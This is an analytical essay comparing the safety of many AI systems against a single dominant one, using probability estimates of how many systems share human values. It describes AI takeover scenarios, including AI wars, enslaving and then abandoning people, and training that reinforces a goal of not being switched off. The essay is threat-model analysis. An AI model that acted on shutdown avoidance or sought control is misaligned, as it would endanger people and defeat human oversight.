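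Suppose three developers run 60 million copies of six models. If all three double their chips, there will be 120 million copies, but still six models and three organisations controlling them. If two of the developers instead stop training models and rent the third's, there can still be 60 million copies, but there will be only two models, and one company can retrain or withdraw every copy. Publishing one model's weights could put hundreds of organisations in control of copies, but there would still be six models.

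### Why the number matters

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that people are probably safer with many systems than with one. Suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 90 percent chance that it doesn't share those values. If many survive, about a tenth will share them. People would then have some powerful advocates, and might gain influence by joining alliances, as small states do.

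This argument depends on how many advocates people need. The table shows the chance that enough systems share human values if each independently has a 10 percent chance of sharing them.

| Number of systems | If people need at least 5 percent of them | If people need at least 20 percent of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent | 26 percent |
| 100 | 98 percent | 0.2 percent |

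If each system independently has a one-in-ten chance of having human values, then the more systems there are, the more likely it is that the share with human values will be close to a tenth. If a good outcome requires only a twentieth of the systems to have human values, a hundred systems are much safer than one. If it requires a fifth, a hundred systems will almost certainly fall short, and a single system is 50 times as likely to succeed.

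#### When the chances are not independent

The calculation assumes that each system's chance of sharing human values is independent of the others', which is clearly wrong for copies with the same weights. It may also be wrong for the six models in the scenario. If the six are independent, the chance that at least one shares human values is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. If each developer's two models always turn out alike, there are only three independent outcomes and the chance is 27 percent. If all six turn out alike, it is 10 percent, the same as for a single system.

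In all three cases, an average of 6 million of the 60 million copies share human values. But when all six models turn out alike, there is a 10 percent chance that every copy shares them and a 90 percent chance that none does.

There is good reason to expect some dependence, because developers train on much of the same text, copy one another's methods, hire one another's researchers and distil one another's models. Wu suggests that training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of not being switched off, so systems that started with different goals might come to behave in similar ways.

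The meaning of the 10 percent also matters. It could mean that one training run in ten goes right, for reasons that vary from run to run, or that there is a 10 percent chance that the industry's standard methods work at all. In the second case, a hundred systems trained with those methods still provide just one chance of success, and only a developer using a different method would add another.

#### The dangers of rivalry

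Competition could also lower each system's chance of sharing human values, because developers in a hurry may spend less time on safety. If rivalry halved that chance from 10 percent to 5 percent, six independent models would give a 26 percent chance that at least one shared human values. Three independent models would give 14 percent, only slightly better than the 10 percent for a single system built with more care.

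On the other hand, having several systems may give people a chance to learn from mistakes. If no early system can take control, developers can study what went wrong with one and train the next differently. They may never get a second attempt if a single system has taken control.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AI systems could kill people as bystanders, even if many of the systems shared human values. If such wars were likely enough, they think gambling on a single system might be safer. Their comparison of people to small states assumes that people would have something to offer an ally. In Wu's worst case, AI systems rule the world and enslave people while they are useful, then let famine or disease wipe them out. Competition among the systems would not prevent this if none of them cared about people, though Wu still concludes that competition is probably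 safer than rule by one AI.

The thought experiment can also include the risk of war. Let s be the chance that people do well among many systems if there is no lasting war, and let w be the chance of such a war. If a war is always disastrous for people, many systems are safer than one when s × (1 − w) is more than 10 percent. If s is 50 percent, many systems are safer when w is below 80 percent. If s is 20 percent, w must be below 50 percent. If s is below 10 percent, as it would be if people needed 20 of 100 independent systems on their side, one system is safer even with no risk of war.
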